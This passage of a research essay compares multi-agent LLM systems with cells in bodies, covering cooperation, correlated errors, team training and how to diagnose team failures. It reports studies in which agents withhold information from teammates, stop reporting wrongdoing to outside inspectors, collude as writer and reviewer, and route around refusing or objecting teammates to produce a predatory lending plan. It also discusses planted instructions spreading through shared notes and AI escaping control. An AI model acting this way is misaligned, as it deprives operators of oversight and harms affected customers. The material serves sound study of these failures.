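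The third experiment used four real copies of a model at a time. Sonnet 4 with group-minded instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when it knew about the copies, whereas Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less. Only seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, and all four models are now old. Still, the results don't look like a consistent preference for a model's own copies.

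Training seems to matter more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Two clones that cared only about their joint total would always cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, against opponents that included its own copies, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable because Opus played only scripted opponents, but a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did.

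Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player that cooperates only to protect its reputation should stop cooperating then. Gemini 3 Pro fit this pattern, cooperating in more than half its moves through round nine and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

Cooperation rates also changed a lot between versions. They fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Testing one version is therefore weak evidence of how much the next will cooperate.

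### When thinking alike helps

Copies of a model may have a reason to cooperate even if they don't care about each other. If two copies have nearly the same context, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will then probably both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. This argument weakens as their contexts diverge, and it applies only if the models reason this way.

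The same similarity causes trouble when agents need to do different things, as when two people meet in a corridor and both keep stepping to the same side. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports experiments in which pairs of identical agents got stuck because each agent's prediction of the other was just its own choice. Every standard method improved when the main model was paired with a capable model from another family, but not significantly when it was paired with a weaker model from its own family.

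An operator can often solve this without a second model. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) notes that agents with the same parameters can act differently if each one's input includes its own number. In one of its simulated tasks, separate parameters also helped less as the agents could see further, because identical agents could then see each other and go after different targets. For two coding subagents, it would probably be enough to number them and have the lower-numbered one edit a shared file first.

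### Shared blind spots

A more dependable effect of shared weights is that agents tend to make the same mistakes. In the web-shop example, the reviewer has a fresh context but the same weights as the writer. If training left the model unable to recognize some kind of security flaw, the writer may introduce the flaw and the reviewer may miss it. Suppose four reviewers each miss 30% of serious flaws. Together they miss about 0.8% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they have identical blind spots. In the second case, the operator is paying for three extra reviews that don't catch any more flaws.

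In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured this in teams of copies of one model with different roles. In one task, an agent wrote code for 280 security-relevant prompts and revised it after comments from four reviewers. The teams reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities, but their shared errors made some kinds worse. In the other two tasks, agents assessed job applicants and scientific papers. In all three, the agents' scores moved closer together over the rounds, drifted towards one end of the scale and then became harder to shift. Agreement late in such a discussion is weak evidence, so an operator should record each agent's verdict before that agent reads the others'.

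Using another company's model only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After adjusting for accuracy, coming from the same company added only about two percentage points, and about seven on a larger leaderboard. More accurate models had more similar errors, which suggests that the problem won't fade as models improve. It also affects models that grade other models, since a grader tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

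Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. For the three models, this comes to about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.1. Even a hundred models as similar as these would be worth only 1.3.

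### Mixed teams as chimeras

A chimera, a body that contains cells from more than one individual, is prone to conflict. When colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* fuse, some strains stop helping to build the body and turn up only in the blood's stem cells and the reproductive organs. But Howe and colleagues also report that *Dictyostelium* cells from several clones can form a larger group that travels further than each clone could alone. The closest counterpart among agents is a system that combines models from several vendors, and the evidence on such systems is also mixed.

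*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three with teams made up of three copies of the same model. Every mixed team coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though scores on basic tasks rose by 1.1 points. By contrast, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mixture of models beat the best single model on logic problems by up to 14 percentage points with eight agents.

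The tasks may explain the difference. Agents that vote on a logic problem can correct one another's mistakes without coordinating their actions, whereas a team in a game has to divide up the work and keep to the division. That would favour copies for building something together and a mixture of models for checking it. But there is reason for caution even about checking, because Ganesh and colleagues found the same problems in mixed teams as in teams of copies. A large gain on logic problems also doesn't show that two vendors' models will notice different security flaws.

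None of these results shows models from different vendors pursuing rival interests, as the strains of a sea squirt do. The closest sign of conflict is in Affonso's games, where cooperative models cooperated less when paired with ones that defected. In a mixed team, the least cooperative model could therefore make the others less cooperative.

### Restarting as a bottleneck

An operator can imitate a bottleneck by starting every subagent from one checkpoint, a saved set of weights, with a context that contains only its task. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding something to the context that misleads the agent from then on, such as an instruction planted on a web page. Over 1,000 steps without a restart, the agent is misled for an average of 37% of its steps. If the operator restarts it every 100 steps, this falls to about 5%.

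The calculation assumes that nothing harmful survives the restart. In *Neurospora*, fusion undid the bottleneck, and shared memory could do the same for agents. A subagent that starts clean and then reads its predecessor's notes has in effect fused with it. In a similar case, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one agent in a hiring team to favour stereotypical candidates. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers removed the first one. Replacing only the agent that caused a problem may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

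A direct test would be to remove the biased agent and compare what happens when the remaining agents keep running, restart with the record of the discussion, or restart without it. If the bias disappears only when they restart without the record, the record was preserving it. If the bias persists even then, it probably comes from the weights.

Restarting an agent also discards what it has learned about the task. A summary for its successor saves some of this, but the summary is more like a bud than an egg, since it can pass on errors along with the useful parts. Nedelcu and May cite a model of a comparable trade-off in biology, in which selfish mutations favour offspring that start from fewer cells, even though those offspring are smaller. By the same logic, an operator who suspects tampering should keep the summary very short, while one who mainly fears losing work can use a longer one.

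Restarting subagents does not remove a fault in the model's weights. A colony with one founder is either free of cheaters or made up entirely of them. In nature, other colonies replace the ones that fail, but an operator with a single model has the equivalent of only one colony. If there is a 1% chance that training gave the model a harmful aim, there is a 1% chance that every subagent has it.

### A checklist for assessors

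1. Record the exact model version behind every agent. Repeat the checks below whenever a version changes.
2. Read each agent's full context, including private instructions and any text from outside, and look for goals that conflict with the operator's or with another agent's.
3. Give the agents a task in which one of them can gain at the group's expense. Use their real instructions, tell them which round is the last, and see whether cooperation collapses there.
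4. Plant known flaws and count how many get past every reviewer. Compare this with the product of the reviewers' individual miss rates, which is what independent reviewers would achieve.
5. If the system mixes models, run the same task with teams of copies, and compare coordination as well as accuracy.
6. List everything that survives a restart, such as notes, summaries, shared files and stored messages. Plant a harmless false statement in one agent's context, restart the agents, and check whether any of them still repeats it.

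## Getting cooperation from parts that were designed rather than selected

Starting every subagent from one checkpoint gives them the same tendencies, but it doesn't make those tendencies cooperative. Natural selection made cells cooperative over hundreds of millions of years, because bodies whose cells worked together left more offspring than bodies whose cells didn't. Most agents have no such history, so their cooperation has to come from somewhere else.

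### How selection between groups favours cooperation

Multilevel selection is natural selection that acts on groups as well as on their members. It occurs when a population is divided into groups within which members are more likely to cooperate and come into conflict, as Michod (2022) explains in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*.

Suppose 20 individuals are split into two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. Cooperators help everyone in their group, so each leaves 2 copies of itself in the group with eight but only 1 in the group with two. Defectors receive the help without giving any, and leave 20% more copies than the cooperators in their group.

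| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| Group with eight cooperators | 8 of 10 (80%) | 16 of 20.8 (77%) |
| Group with two cooperators | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 11.6 (17%) |
| Both groups together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 32.4 (56%) |

The cooperators' share falls in each group yet rises overall, because the group with more of them grows so much faster. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. For groups of equal size, the change in the overall share is

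Cov(*W*, *p*) / *M* + E(*W* × Δ*p*) / *M*.

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share within the group, *W* is the average number of copies each member leaves, and *M* is the average of *W* over the groups. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster, and E is an average over groups. In the example, *W* is 2.08 in one group and 1.16 in the other. Selection between groups, the covariance term, adds 8.52 percentage points to the overall share of cooperators, and selection within groups subtracts 2.96.

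If helping makes no difference to a group's growth, so that cooperators leave 1 copy and defectors 1.2 in both groups, the cooperators' share falls to 10 in 22, or about 45%. If success doesn't affect how many copies anyone leaves, both terms are zero and the share stays at 50%.

Even the gain in the table is temporary if groups never break up. At the same rates of copying, the cooperators' share peaks at about 61% after three generations and drops below half by the eighth, as defectors take over the successful group from inside. For cooperation to last, new groups must keep forming in which cooperators are mostly with other cooperators. Starting each body from a single cell achieves this.

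The biologist George Williams concluded in 1966 that a group evolves useful adaptations only if selection acts on groups, and that selection among the members tends to undermine those adaptations. Wilson (2024) calls this Williams' rule in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*.

Most agent systems fit the case in which success doesn't affect copying. A developer trains a model, and somebody else runs several copies of it together. The reviewer in the web-shop example isn't copied less often for doing a careless job, or more often for using more than its share of the computing budget, so neither cooperation nor cheating spreads.

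### Instructions and individual training

The simplest substitute for selection is an instruction. The operator tells a subagent what its job is, what to leave alone and when to report back. An instruction takes effect immediately and anyone can read it, but other text in the context can contradict it, and the model may refuse or be unable to follow it.

That willingness comes from training, usually on tasks that the model did alone, so it may not carry over to teamwork. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists that share files and a message board. Two models that hadn't trained in it, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each did worse as a team than as a single agent in the same system on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The paper's own model, Avalon-M1-Mini, trained in such teams and did better as a team on 12 of the 16,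 with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points across all 16.

This suggests that teamwork is partly a separate skill, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause because the researchers couldn't afford to train a matching model on the same tasks without teams. A single agent recovered about four fifths of the team's gain when it could write as much text as the whole team. The team's clearer advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

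A capable model may need less training to work in a team. Zarov and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, given only messaging tools, organised themselves into two tiers to write computer-checked proofs. About a dozen became sub-leads. On a different task, the same model stayed in one tier.

### Rewarding the whole team

Joint training comes closest to what selection did for cells. In Avalon's training, all the agents run on the same weights, and a team typically makes 16 attempts at each task. The training program strengthens what the agents did in attempts with an above-average total reward and weakens what they did in attempts with a below-average one, making the same adjustment for every agent in a team. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool, because roles that succeed become more common.

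In Price equation terms, a team reward keeps selection between groups but removes selection within them, because an agent can't gain by outdoing its teammates. If all members of each group in the earlier example left the same number of copies, 2.08 in one group and 1.16 in the other, the cooperators' share would rise to 58.5% instead of 55.6%.

The drawback is that every agent gets the same reward, regardless of what it contributed. Suppose the password feature works, but the reviewer approved it without reading the code. Training will reinforce the reviewer's carelessness as much as the writer's skill. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding, in which one subagent contributes almost nothing and gets equal credit, among the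 recurring failures of such training.

Free-riding has a different cause here than among people. A lazy worker saves effort, which is worth something to the worker. A subagent on a pure team reward saves nothing that counts towards its reward, and would earn more if it helped the team succeed. It stays idle because the training signal is too blurred to correct it. (A penalty for long answers would change this by giving each agent a private cost of working.)

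Judging one agent's contribution from the team's score gets harder as the team grows. If nine agents contribute equally and independently, each accounts for only a ninth of the variation in the score, so it takes about nine times as many attempts to learn whether one of them did well. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator and leaving the subagents' weights fixed. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers gave two reasons for this choice: it was unclear which agent deserved credit, and training was unstable.

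Avalon shows that joint training can work anyway, at least with up to nine agents and very large batches of attempts. Over 200 training steps, its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. However, the researchers imposed the CEO and penalised teams that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so not everything about the teams emerged from the reward.

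### Crediting each agent

Several groups of researchers try to work out each agent's contribution instead. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train pairs in which a "Thinker" reasons about a mathematics problem and a "Solver" gives the answer. They credit the Thinker with

*R*(both) − *R*(Solver alone),

where *R* is the reward for the final answer. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets nothing. This differs from paying each agent for its own output, which would bring back competition within the team. The Thinker can't affect how the Solver does alone, so it can raise its credit only by raising the team's reward.

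With one training algorithm, this method beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models. On the main test, the gains were between 1 and 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests varied a lot. On one set of competition problems, one model rose from 25% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also uses extra computation to run the Solver alone, so spending that computation on additional ordinary training might give some of the same benefit.

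Other results are similarly mixed. In *COSAC* (2026), four small models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, individual credit led to a final reward of 0.91, against 0.84 for a method without it. With a different reward, the other method did better, and the error margins overlapped both times. *LangMARL* (2026) reports a clearer drop in performance in two cooperative games when a shared reward replaced individual credit.

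It is easier to find out what an action was worth with text agents than with robots. A program can go back to the moment a text agent sent a message, substitute another message and run the team again from there. With a robot, a researcher would have to put the world back as it was. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) bases its method of assigning credit on this ability to replay text. The method should work less well for agents that send emails or change live websites, because rewinding the text doesn't undo those actions.

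Measuring agents' contributions by removing one agent at a time can undervalue redundant safety checks. If two reviewers both catch the same security hole, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Training on this signal doesn't encourage agents to act as backups, although bodies depend on redundant checks to control cell division. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the smaller teams it could have joined and would give each reviewer half the credit. But nine agents can form 512 teams, counting the empty one, so calculating the value exactly takes a lot of computation.

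Li and colleagues also tried letting the agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings adjust a basic reward of 1 or −1 by less than 0.2. An agent with a higher rating gets more of the credit for a right answer and more of the blame for a wrong one, so an agent gains by claiming a larger role whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. The incentive is weak because the adjustment is small, but it gives agents a reason to compete with their teammates, which a plain team reward doesn't.

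### What a team reward leaves out

Selection acting on whole bodies made cells serve their own body but put no pressure on them to serve anyone else. Similarly, a team reward trains agents to produce whatever earns the reward, which may not serve the operator, who is outside the team.

Zarov and colleagues put Avalon through simulated emergencies at several points in its training. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee. In a second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, and in a third, a company wanted engineers to sign a falsified safety report. At each point, no agent seized control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign.

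Reports to people outside the team, by contrast, fell during training. At step 50, every run of the takeover scenario included a report to an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, at most 7% included either a report to the inspector or a petition to the committee. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. The share of engineers who told a regulator about the falsified report dropped from 68% to under 40%, then recovered to 53% by the end. The agents usually still recognised the problem and discussed it among themselves. The researchers suggest that they stopped reporting to outsiders because training never rewarded it, but didn't test that explanation.

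Training agents together also failed to produce a general habit of cooperation. In one game, agents chose how much to give to a common pool. Average giving was 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about 50%. When players could punish one another, it stayed between 94% and 97%. In another game, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger, risky one that required at least six of them to choose it. The share choosing the risky option fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning expressed more worry about what the others would do, but didn't become more openly selfish.

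A team reward can train agents to work well together on the tasks it covers without training them to trust strangers or keep the operator informed. An operator who wants reports should reward accurate ones during training and check that the agents don't raise false alarms to collect the reward.

### Where selection comes back

Selection requires only that things vary, copies resemble their originals, and some things leave more copies than others. Agent systems can meet these conditions even if nobody intends to breed agents.

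Prompts are the easiest case. An operator can ask a model to write variants of a prompt, test them, keep the best and repeat. Methods such as Promptbreeder and GEPA automate this process, called prompt evolution. The result depends on what the operator scores. If the operator copies the prompts of whichever subagents closed the most bug reports, a prompt that leads its subagent to take the easy reports and leave the difficult ones to its teammates will spread, and the teams will get worse. If the operator instead copies all the prompts from the best team, that prompt will spread only when its whole team does well.

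Luck also limits how well scoring teams works. If 20 equally good teams each attempt 100 different tasks and succeed 70% of the time, the best will typically score eight or nine percentage points above average by chance. The winning team can easily include a slightly harmful prompt, which the operator will copy along with the rest.

Customers also select agents by keeping the ones that seem to work and dropping the others, and vendors imitate what sells. This favours honest agents if customers can check the results. If they can't, an agent that hides its failures may look more reliable than one that admits them.

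Text can also spread without anyone choosing it, because agents copy notes into summaries, shared files and messages. If each copy of a note leads to an average of 1.2 copies in the next round, 10 copies become about 62 after ten rounds. With an average of 0.8, only about one remains. Even a false or useless note can spread if it is easy to pass on, and a line such as "include this in every summary" might be enough. A similar process spread the hiring bias that outlasted the agent that introduced it. An operator can push the average below one by deleting shared notes on a schedule and letting agents keep only those that a separate check confirms.

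### Ecological scaffolding

Copying the best team's prompts as a set makes the team a unit of selection, even though its agents did nothing to bring this about. Biologists call this ecological scaffolding, in which an outside structure makes groups vary, reproduce and pass on their traits before they can do so themselves.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives the example of pond microbes that must hold on to a reed to grow at the surface, where there is oxygen. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. The mat eventually gets too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed. Mats that last longer therefore start more new mats. Cells that grow slowly but make a strong glue can win in the long run, even if faster-growing cells beat them within a mat.

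Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers grew mixtures of them in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they discarded half the mixtures and started two new ones from each of the rest, using about 100 cells for each new mixture. When they chose at random which mixtures to keep, the green strain, which grew faster, took over completely within 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an even balance, both strains survived, because this outside rule offset the green strain's faster growth.

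An operator could do the same with agent teams by running them in separate workspaces, discarding the worse half and starting two new teams from the prompts and notes of each survivor. The risk is that selecting for closed bug reports will produce closed bug reports whether or not the bugs are fixed, just as the researchers got colour by selecting for colour. The workspaces also need to be isolated, as the wells were, because if agents can pass notes between them, a selfish prompt can spread without its team having to succeed.

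In the bacteria, the balance depended on the researchers' rule. Rainey cites mathematical models in which the two strains evolve ways to correct the balance themselves and maintain that balance after the rule ends. A team of agents that reached this stage would keep reproducing its way of working without the operator selecting it, which is a good reason for the operator to keep control of copying.

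### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. They mainly compare this to the origin of complex cells, when one microbe joined with another that became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell with energy. In their picture, AI would coordinate information and decisions, while people would supply energy and reproduction.

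Rainey's 2023 paper describes a scaffold that could start this, a hypothetical law requiring everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Families would then pass on AI along with genes, and selection could favour combinations that left more children. In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey says that today's language models don't form lineages of this kind, because companies update them without the models reproducing. Rainey also warns that whichever part started the partnership needn't end up in charge, so people could end up in a subordinate role like that of mitochondria in cells.

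The family version looks unlikely. A human generation lasts more than 20 years, and companies replace their models within months. An update also reaches every family at once, which removes much of the inherited variation that selection needs. The 2026 paper describes a faster version, in which a business stores its routines and training methods in an AI system that others can copy to start similar businesses. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copy themselves most reliably, and those businesses would tend to keep the employees who comply with the AI's routines. This needs no change in human biology and could happen within years.

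Becoming one unit of selection would not by itself make people and AI a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats whether they form one as a separate question about how the combination is organised. For someone running a team of agents, a more pressing concern is the warning in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), that AI that evolves by Darwinian principles could become unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable.

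### Is it better to have no selection?

Selection causes much of the conflict inside bodies. *Our Bodies Are Not Machines* (Ågren and Patten, 2026) describes genes in the mammalian fetus that are active only in the copy from the mother or only in the copy from the father. Selection favours different amounts of growth for maternal and paternal copies, so some of these genes increase growth and others restrain it, and each group has become stronger in response to the other. An engineer would turn both down or leave them out. Subagents that were never selected against one another should not have built-in conflicts of this kind.

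*The Selfish Machine* discusses a broader version of this argument, in which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun hold that AI has no reason to develop drives for dominance because evolution didn't produce it. A common reply is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay running and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. That reason doesn't depend on evolution, so the absence of selection removes only one source of selfish behaviour.

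Designing the parts also removes the process that tuned the body's defences. Bodies that failed to stop cancers early in life left fewer offspring, so natural selection tested controls such as TP53 against failures that no designer had to foresee. A designed control, such as a limit on a subagent's turns, has not been tested in this way.

Selection doesn't produce perfect defences either. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on selection and agency, gives a rough condition for when cheating persists. Chance swamps any advantage smaller than about one divided by the size of the population. Suppose a part gains an advantage *s* by cheating and costs the whole *r* × *s*. Cheating can then spread and survive when

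1 / (number of parts) ≤ *s* ≤ 1 / (*r* × number of wholes).

With a million parts, a thousand wholes and *r* equal to 1, that covers advantages between one in a million and one in a thousand. There are too few wholes for selection to act against the damage.

Designing agents without selecting among them seems the safer starting point for a small team, because an operator can add tests more easily than remove rivalries. But the operator then has to do the testing that evolution did for bodies, by planting faulty or hostile subagents and counting how many the safeguards miss. If the safeguards catch all of 300 varied planted subagents, the true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below 1%. The operator should keep these results out of any score used to choose which prompts to copy, since repeated selection would favour prompts that pass the test without being safe.

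## Telling defection from miscoordination when a group of agents fails

An operator can plant faults to learn how often the safeguards miss them. Choosing a safeguard also requires knowing why teams fail. Stricter supervision does little to help two honest subagents that misunderstood each other. If a subagent understood its instructions and did something else, making them clearer will do little to fix the problem.

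### Three failures that can look the same

Suppose the web shop's password feature goes live with a security hole that one subagent had already found. The subagent may have kept quiet because the operator scored it on how many jobs it finished, and reporting the hole would have reopened one. That would be defection, where a part gains or pursues its own aim at the expense of the whole. Or the subagent may have described the hole in a file that no other subagent opened. That would be miscoordination, where parts want the same result but fail to achieve it together. Or the writer and the reviewer may have agreed to approve each other's work without reading it. That would be collusion, where parts cooperate with one another against the operator's wishes.

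The faulty code could be identical in all three cases, but a different change would have prevented it in each. A different incentive, such as a score for the security of the whole release, would have prevented the defection. Better information would have prevented the miscoordination, and cutting contact between the writer and the reviewer would have prevented the collusion. An operator can make each change and rerun the task, which is usually easier than working out what a subagent intended. None of these changes will help if the subagent can't do its job, so the operator has to rule that out first.

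Bodies fail in similar ways. A cancer cell that multiplies at the body's expense is defecting, and tumour cells that share growth factors are colluding. A cleft palate, which occurs when the two sides of the roof of the mouth don't join in the embryo, is closer to miscoordination because no cell leaves more descendants as a result. Surgeons treat it by repairing the palate, whereas they treat a tumour by removing it.

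Agent teams often fail even when no agent has an aim of its own. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues traced team failures to problems in specifying tasks, coordinating and verifying results. These categories describe where a failure appears, but not necessarily why it happened. For example, a subagent that ignores a message may have missed it, misunderstood it or preferred its own plan.

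More capable models avoid some basic breakdowns. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, copies of GPT-5-mini often failed to send one another correctly formatted emails, while copies of Claude Opus 4.1 worked together well enough to beat a single agent on business goals. The failures that remain in teams of more capable models are harder to spot and explain.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other to separate unwillingness from inability. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with different pieces of information from a set of 100, and a public directory lists who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Agents can request and send pieces at no cost, and a sender keeps its own copy. Each agent earns revenue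 only from its own tasks, but is told to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

An ideal agent requests everything it needs in one round and submits its finished tasks in the next, so ten such agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds, or ten two-round cycles. A simple program that played this way averaged 204. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, and copies of OpenAI's o3 17%.

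A low score could mean that agents don't answer requests, or that they are bad at making requests and submitting tasks. Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to tell these apart. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. If they still did badly, they were probably unwilling to share. In the other version, software answered every request truthfully, so a poor result suggested that the agents were bad at requesting pieces or submitting tasks.

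The researchers also tried two fixes in the original game. One spelled out three steps: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. The other paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 in game money for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The first three columns of figures below give output as a share of the 204-task maximum. The last two give the change in output from the original game.

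| Model | Original game | Requests automated | Answers automated | With explicit steps | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
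| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |

The evidence for defection is clearest for o3. It did very well when software answered requests for it and very badly when it had to answer them itself, and the bonus nearly tripled its output, from 34 tasks to 100. The researchers searched the agents' private reasoning for phrases about withholding or leverage and found them in 39% of o3's entries and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. Withholding a little can do a lot of damage because a task needs all four pieces. If each piece has a 60% chance of arriving on time, all four arrive on time only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

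GPT-5-mini also looked unwilling, yet the explicit steps helped it more than the bonus did. Perhaps it took "cooperate" to mean fair trading until the instructions ruled that out, in which case it didn't know what the operator wanted. The bonus may partly have worked in the same way, since an agent paid to share can infer that sharing matters.

More oddly, o3-mini completed only a third as many tasks with automated requests as in the original game. An unwilling agent shouldn't get worse because others ask more reliably, and explicit talk of withholding appeared in just 0.1% of o3-mini's reasoning. The stream of automated requests may have confused it, so calling it unwilling seems premature. Even for o3, withholding can't explain every failure, because with requests automated, its agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they already had every piece.

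Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at getting what it needed. The explicit steps raised its output only to 75 tasks, so knowing the right steps evidently wasn't enough for it to carry them out.

A third fix hid the other agents' earnings, in case comparing earnings made the agents competitive. Output more than doubled for GPT-4.1-mini, though only to 25 tasks, and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. This fix also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts, so it isn't clear which change affected output.

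By the incentive test, o3 was defecting. But unlike a cancer cell, which gains by cheating, o3's agents gained nothing by withholding. They more closely resemble Levin's cell whose self has shrunk, since they treated their own tasks as the ones that mattered. However, Levin attributes that shrinking to lost contact, and these agents could message everyone without penalty. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the ranking matters less than the method, which an operator can use on any team whose members depend on one another's answers.

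### Teams that lose a constraint

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied a less obvious failure. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built on the same model, using five models in all. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client whose business goal conflicted with other people's interests. The researchers based each of these tasks on conduct that a US regulator had alleged was unlawful. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and one wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

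In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and in its data, poorer households and some minority communities generated the most revenue. A single copy of Opus 4.1 refused to target these groups and suggested products that would improve customers' finances. A team of copies proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report average scores for this task on scales from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

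Refusals explain only part of this difference. A panel of models graded the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents averaged 2.92 points more than teams. They also refused more often, and a refusal usually gets a very high ethics score. When the researchers removed all refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Refusals therefore accounted for

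(2.92 − 2.27) / 2.92 ≈ 22%

of the original gap. The other 78% remained when both sides did the work. People who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which kind of system had written them, also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Only one person rated each proposal, though, so the study can't show how far raters would agree.

A team can work around a refusal that would end the job for a single agent. In the experiments, agents stopped emailing those that refused and carried on with the rest. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of refusing, and the team stops only if all five refuse. If they decide independently, the team stops about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 60% unless they always agreed.

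The main explanation for the rest of the gap is compartmentalisation. When a manager divides a job, each agent sees only its own part, and constraints left out of that part tend to get lost. Bureaucracies have a similar weakness. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did their work.

In one run of the news recommender, an agent documented the aim of limiting misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. That ranking would suit a list for moderators to check, so the second agent may have misunderstood what the list was for. If so, this was miscoordination, and one more sentence in that agent's instructions could have prevented it.

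Some agents did raise concerns by email, so missing information doesn't explain everything. Others ignored the concerns and then left the agents who raised them out of later messages. This partly resembles how tumour cells lose the signals that restrain them. But the agents that excluded the others gained nothing for themselves. They were concentrating on their assigned jobs, and the objections got in the way.

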